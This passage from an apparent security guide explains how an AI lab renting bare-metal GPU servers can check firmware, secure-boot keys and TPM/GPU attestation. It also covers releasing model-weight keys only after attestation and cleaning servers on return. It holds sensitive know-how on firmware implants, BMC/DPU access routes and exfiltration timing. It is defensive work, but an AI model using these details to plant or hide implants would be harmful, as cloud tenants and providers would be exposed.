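Attestation is stronger because the suspect firmware can't forge the signature on the report. The best reports come from a separate root-of-trust chip that reads the flash directly, because a TPM relies on the host's early start-up code to supply its hashes.

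### Parts, versions and open routes

A platform certificate is a signed document in which the manufacturer records a server's model, serial number and internal components. In its guide, the NSA advises buyers to verify the signature and compare the recorded details with the machine. NIST worked with tools for these checks from Dell, HPE, Intel and the NSA. According to the NSA, most server manufacturers offered platform certificates in 2023, some only as an option.

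A tenant didn't buy the machine, so it has to ask the provider for the certificate. If the provider has replaced a network card since the certificate was issued, the certificate won't match the machine, and the tenant will also need the repair record.

A part's stored identity isn't always reliable. Moore found that even the lowest ordinary level of BMC account can permanently rewrite a memory module's identity on two generations of HPE controller. The list is still worth keeping because it helps the lab notice if the provider later swaps the machine.

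Nanos and colleagues offer a free tool that compares a rented machine's firmware versions with a list of minimum safe versions, which they update daily from security bulletins. An audit takes a few minutes. The host can usually read the firmware versions of the UEFI, GPUs, drives and network cards. The provider has to supply the BMC's version if it has closed the in-band channel to the BMC.

An outdated version may also have let earlier tenants exploit the same flaw. An up-to-date version is less informative about past exposure, since the provider may have installed it recently. Only a few of the providers in the same tests had an automated system for tracking security bulletins, and most of the others updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer.

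The lab should next test whether its own administrator account can reach the DPU or BMC. When a DPU is in its default mode, the RShim connection can appear on the host as a device and an extra network interface. Nanos and colleagues look for this link from inside the tenant's system, where it shouldn't exist. The lab needs the right driver installed for this test, because without it the link may not appear even if the connection is available.

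Routes to the BMC include the in-band command channel, an internal network link and the provider's management network. Katchinskiy and Kadkoda end their talk with a checklist tenants can use to look for open routes. A lab only needs to establish that a route is open, so it has no reason to log in or change anything.

If the lab finds an open route, the provider should close it and reflash the component it leads to, because earlier tenants could probably have used the same route.

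### Secure-boot keys and boot entries

Secure boot depends on four sets of records in UEFI. A platform key authorises changes to a small group of exchange keys, which authorise changes to an allow list and a deny list. UEFI should block code that is on the deny list or missing from the allow list.

NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes a normal configuration, in which the platform key comes from the server's manufacturer and the exchange keys and allow list contain certificates from the manufacturer and Microsoft. Warning signs include test certificates, records in the wrong list, and a permissive mode that doesn't block anything. A provider may have a good reason to add its own key, but it should be able to identify that key.

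A server's report that secure boot is on is weak evidence that secure boot is working. BlackLotus, malware that attacked the Windows start-up process, left machines reporting that secure boot was active and enforcing when it was not. Fast-boot settings can also make UEFI skip checks on code that it uses often or that hasn't changed. According to the NSA, restoring the factory keys solves most configuration problems. A tenant will usually have to ask the provider to do this, because the provider controls the UEFI settings menu.

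UEFI boot entries list the disks or network locations a server can start from. An entry with an unfamiliar name or address may be left over from an earlier tenant. It may be harmless, but it suggests that the provider didn't reset the UEFI variables between tenants. Finding only familiar entries doesn't show that the firmware is clean.

### Signed reports, verified elsewhere

The verifier should be a machine the lab already trusts, preferably outside the provider's cloud. It first checks that the TPM's certificate comes from a genuine manufacturer. NICo requires an operator to install the manufacturers' certificates by hand. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* explains that a person needs to confirm that each certificate came from a reputable source.

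The lab must also choose its own nonce. One interface on the switch trays of NVIDIA's GB200 racks makes the nonce optional, and NVIDIA says the BMC generates one if the caller leaves it out. A compromised BMC could then return an old report with its old nonce, and the signature would still be valid.

A GPU signs a report on its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The report doesn't cover the driver itself, according to a reply in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, so the lab has to include the driver when it measures its own operating system. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* describes a public NVIDIA service that lists reference values for the firmware of GPUs, ConnectX-7 network cards and switches.

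If a provider reports that a server passed its own attestation, the lab should ask where the reference values came from. NICo uses a machine's initial measurements as the reference values, which NVIDIA calls "trust on first use", so an implant present from the start would pass.

A match doesn't show that the settings are safe either. In NVIDIA's example, the log from a Dell server records that secure boot was off. If those measurements became the reference values, the server would keep passing the check with secure boot off.

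### Example: 32 servers and one different measurement

Suppose a lab receives 32 servers of the same model with the same UEFI version. The verifier accepts every signature and nonce, but server 19 has a different value in one TPM register. The table shortens each value to four characters.

| Register | What it covers | 31 servers | Server 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | UEFI code | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Option ROMs and drivers from cards | a94f | **3d08** |
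| 4 | Boot loader | 51b6 | 51b6 |
| 7 | Secure-boot settings and keys | e270 | e270 |

The lab leaves out register 1 because its value depends on the boot order, which can differ for ordinary reasons. ZEDEDA's *Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide* says a changed boot order is the most common reason for a new value in that register, often after someone adds or removes a bootable device. NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements* similarly includes only the register values that stay the same across machines and configurations.

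The lab can't tell from the value 3d08 what changed because, as Intel notes, nobody can work backwards from a register to the individual measurements. It has to compare the servers' event logs. Suppose each log has 29 entries for drivers in register 2, as in NVIDIA's Dell example, and server 19's log differs from the others in only one of them, the entry for a network card. Such entries often don't name the driver, so the lab uses the recorded device path to find the card.

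A different log would have pointed to a different explanation:

| What the log shows | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash differs | The provider replaced or updated a card | Someone altered the card's option ROM | The manufacturer's hash for that version, supported by the repair record |
| The same hashes in a different order | Devices started in a different order | Unlikely, since no code has changed | Several restarts, to see whether the order varies |
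| An extra entry | The server has an additional card or driver | Someone added code that runs at start-up | The parts list and the manufacturer's hash |
| The log doesn't reproduce the register | A software bug or faulty hardware | Malware edited the log | A second verifier, then a reading of the flash from outside |

The result in the last row has been a false alarm for some users. *TPM PCR0 differs from reconstruction*, a help page for the Linux firmware-update tool fwupd, lists four possible causes: malware, an error in the log, an error in fwupd's own calculation and a hardware failure. fwupd's developers have fixed several bugs that produced false mismatches.

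The lab can estimate the chance that server 19 carries an implant. In the earlier illustration, 5 of a provider's 2,000 servers carry implants. Suppose that all five implants change register 2, and that repairs have left another 40 clean servers with a different card version. Of the 45 servers that would stand out, 5, or 11%, would carry implants.

The lab can update this estimate by comparing the unusual hash with the manufacturer's reference values. If the hash matches a genuine version, the lab can rule out an altered option ROM on that card. If it matches nothing, and only 4 of the 40 repaired servers have versions with no published hash, the chance that server 19 is hostile rises to 5 in 9, or 56%. A repair record alone wouldn't show that the card is safe, because an attacker could have altered the replacement.

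Server 19 could also have a new, safe version of the card's firmware while the other 31 servers have an old one with a known flaw, so the lab should look up both hashes.

### Releasing keys only after attestation

To make access to the model weights depend on attestation, the lab stores them encrypted and keeps the key on a service that the provider doesn't control:

1. The server starts without the weights, and its TPM creates a new pair of encryption keys. The TPM will use the private key only while its registers hold the approved values.
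2. The server asks for the weights key, and the service replies with a nonce.
3. The server returns its signed reports and the TPM's new public key, with proof that the private key is in that TPM.
4. The service checks the reports against the lab's reference values and confirms that the TPM belongs to a server the lab has accepted.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights key with the TPM's public key and sends it.

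Tying the new key pair to the TPM prevents another machine from using an intercepted reply. The service should also require reports from the GPUs, network cards, BMC and DPU where available. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, written for confidential computing, is a useful model for the policy. It records details such as the BIOS version, BMC firmware, processor microcode and GPU firmware, and lists who is responsible for the evidence.

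NICo uses the same principle on the provider's side. A server that fails attestation never receives the certificates it needs to communicate with most of the system, though its software keeps requesting them once a minute for up to ten years. But NVIDIA documents a setting that automatically approves every report from every machine at a site, and warns operators to use it with caution.

A busy lab will be tempted to take the same shortcut when a large training run is waiting. The lab can make this harder by requiring two people to approve any new reference value. It also needs a quick way to add values after a planned update, or staff will look for ways around the service.

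### What remains exposed once the weights are in memory

On ordinary bare metal, the server holds the decrypted weights in readable form in its own memory and then in the GPUs' memory. The key service can refuse later requests, but it can't take back a copy that the server has already decrypted.

Someone who breaks into the host can then read the weights, as can some devices with direct access to memory. The lab should therefore confirm that the host's memory protection is on. NVIDIA's example log from the Dell server also shows that protection against direct memory access was disabled during start-up.

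Confidential computing reduces this exposure by sending the key to a protected virtual machine instead of the ordinary host. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, AI applications can run there unchanged, but the drivers and other system software beneath them need substantial changes.

Limits on outgoing traffic also help, because model weights are large. Suppose an implant in the BMC has access to 1 TB of weights, which is 8 trillion bits. Over a 1 gigabit per second management connection, it could send them all in about 2.2 hours. If the provider limited each BMC's outgoing traffic to 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 93 days. The lab can't set that limit itself, so it has to ask the provider.

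This protection doesn't help with smaller secrets, because an encryption key or a password takes a fraction of a second to send even at the lower speed. A lab should give each server only the credentials it needs and make them expire quickly.

### When a server fails a check

The lab should first cut the server off from its other machines and make sure the key service will refuse it. The lab should leave the server powered on for now, because a restart resets the TPM's start-up registers and replaces the event log.

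The tenant should then save the evidence somewhere other than the server, including the signed reports, nonces, certificates, event log, parts list and the time of each check. After that, it can restart the server to see whether the difference persists. Nobody should update the firmware until someone has copied it.

The right response depends on the failure. If the firmware is outdated, the provider can update it and the lab can repeat the check. If a route to the BMC or DPU is open, the provider needs to reflash the device as well as change the setting. If a measurement remains unexplained, the lab should refuse the server. NSA advises buyers to treat machines that fail acceptance tests as defective and return them, and to write this right into the purchase contract. A tenant can ask for the same clause in a rental agreement.

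The provider should supply:

- the repair and firmware history for that serial number
- signed reports from the BMC and DPU that include the lab's nonce
- a hash of the flash contents, read by something other than the suspect component
- a list of any other servers in the delivery that the same earlier tenants used

If the provider confirms an implant, the lab should stop using the related servers until someone has checked them too. The replacement server should not be one of those related servers, and it should go through the same checks.

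The lab will be under commercial pressure to reflash the server quickly and return to work. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, holding one eight-GPU server for two days costs $1,152. If the lab can't start work without all 32 servers, the delay costs $36,864. Ordering a few spare servers in advance removes most of that pressure.

If a check fails after the server has received secrets, the lab has to treat the failure as a possible breach. Even if it replaces the server, it should revoke every credential that was on the machine and assume that someone may have copied the weights.

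### Handing the server back

When a rental ends, the lab becomes the earlier tenant, and its data is at risk. The lab can remove some of the data but needs the provider to remove the rest.

| Place | What the lab may leave behind | What the lab can do | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local drives | Weights, training data, logs | Encrypt from the first day, then erase the drives and destroy the keys | Erase each drive and report the result |
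| Provider's storage | Virtual boot disks, volumes, backups | Encrypt and delete them | Delete its remaining copies |
| BMC | Event logs, console output, crash data | Keep secrets off the console | Delete the logs, including copies elsewhere |
| TPM | Keys and small records | Delete what it stored | Clear the chip and confirm it |
| UEFI | Boot entries, the lab's own keys, changed settings | Remove its boot entries | Restore the standard keys and settings |
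| Memory | Weights and encryption keys | Shut down the server | Overwrite the memory or disconnect mains power |

Encryption from the first day also protects the data on drives that fail during the rental, since a technician may remove a drive before the lab can erase it. The lab should keep the encryption keys off the server, so that destroying them makes any data left on the drive unreadable.

A lab that erases only the drives inside the server could leave data in the provider's storage. Lambda, for example, uses the DPU to present a virtual boot disk and manage storage volumes.

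BMC logs are easy to overlook because the tenant normally can't see them. In the Cloudborne test, the old logs were still there for the next customer. Moore also lists commands that let some BMCs read crash dumps and the state of the host's processors. A lab can reduce the risk of leaking passwords and keys by keeping them out of console output and error messages.

Boot entries left on a returned server can reveal the names or addresses of a lab's internal servers. The lab's own secure-boot keys are a bigger problem, because the next tenant's machine would accept any code signed with them. That tenant might also find the unfamiliar keys and suspect an attack.

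Before releasing the server, the lab should deregister its TPM from the lab's key service. The TPM's built-in identity doesn't change with the tenant, so the next customer could otherwise contact the service from a machine that is still registered. The lab should also revoke any certificates and access keys it issued to the server.

After releasing a server, a tenant can see only part of the cleaning process. NVIDIA says tenants using NICo can follow the status of the release and see errors intended for them. The detailed results are in the provider's administrative tools. The lab should ask the provider for a copy of the cleaning record, including the results for each drive and the TPM.

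Shortly before handing the server back, the lab should collect a final set of signed reports and compare them with those from delivery. If they match, the lab has some evidence against a later claim that it altered the firmware. If they differ and the provider gave no notice of an update, the lab should investigate before releasing the server, because someone may have changed the firmware while the lab's weights were in memory.
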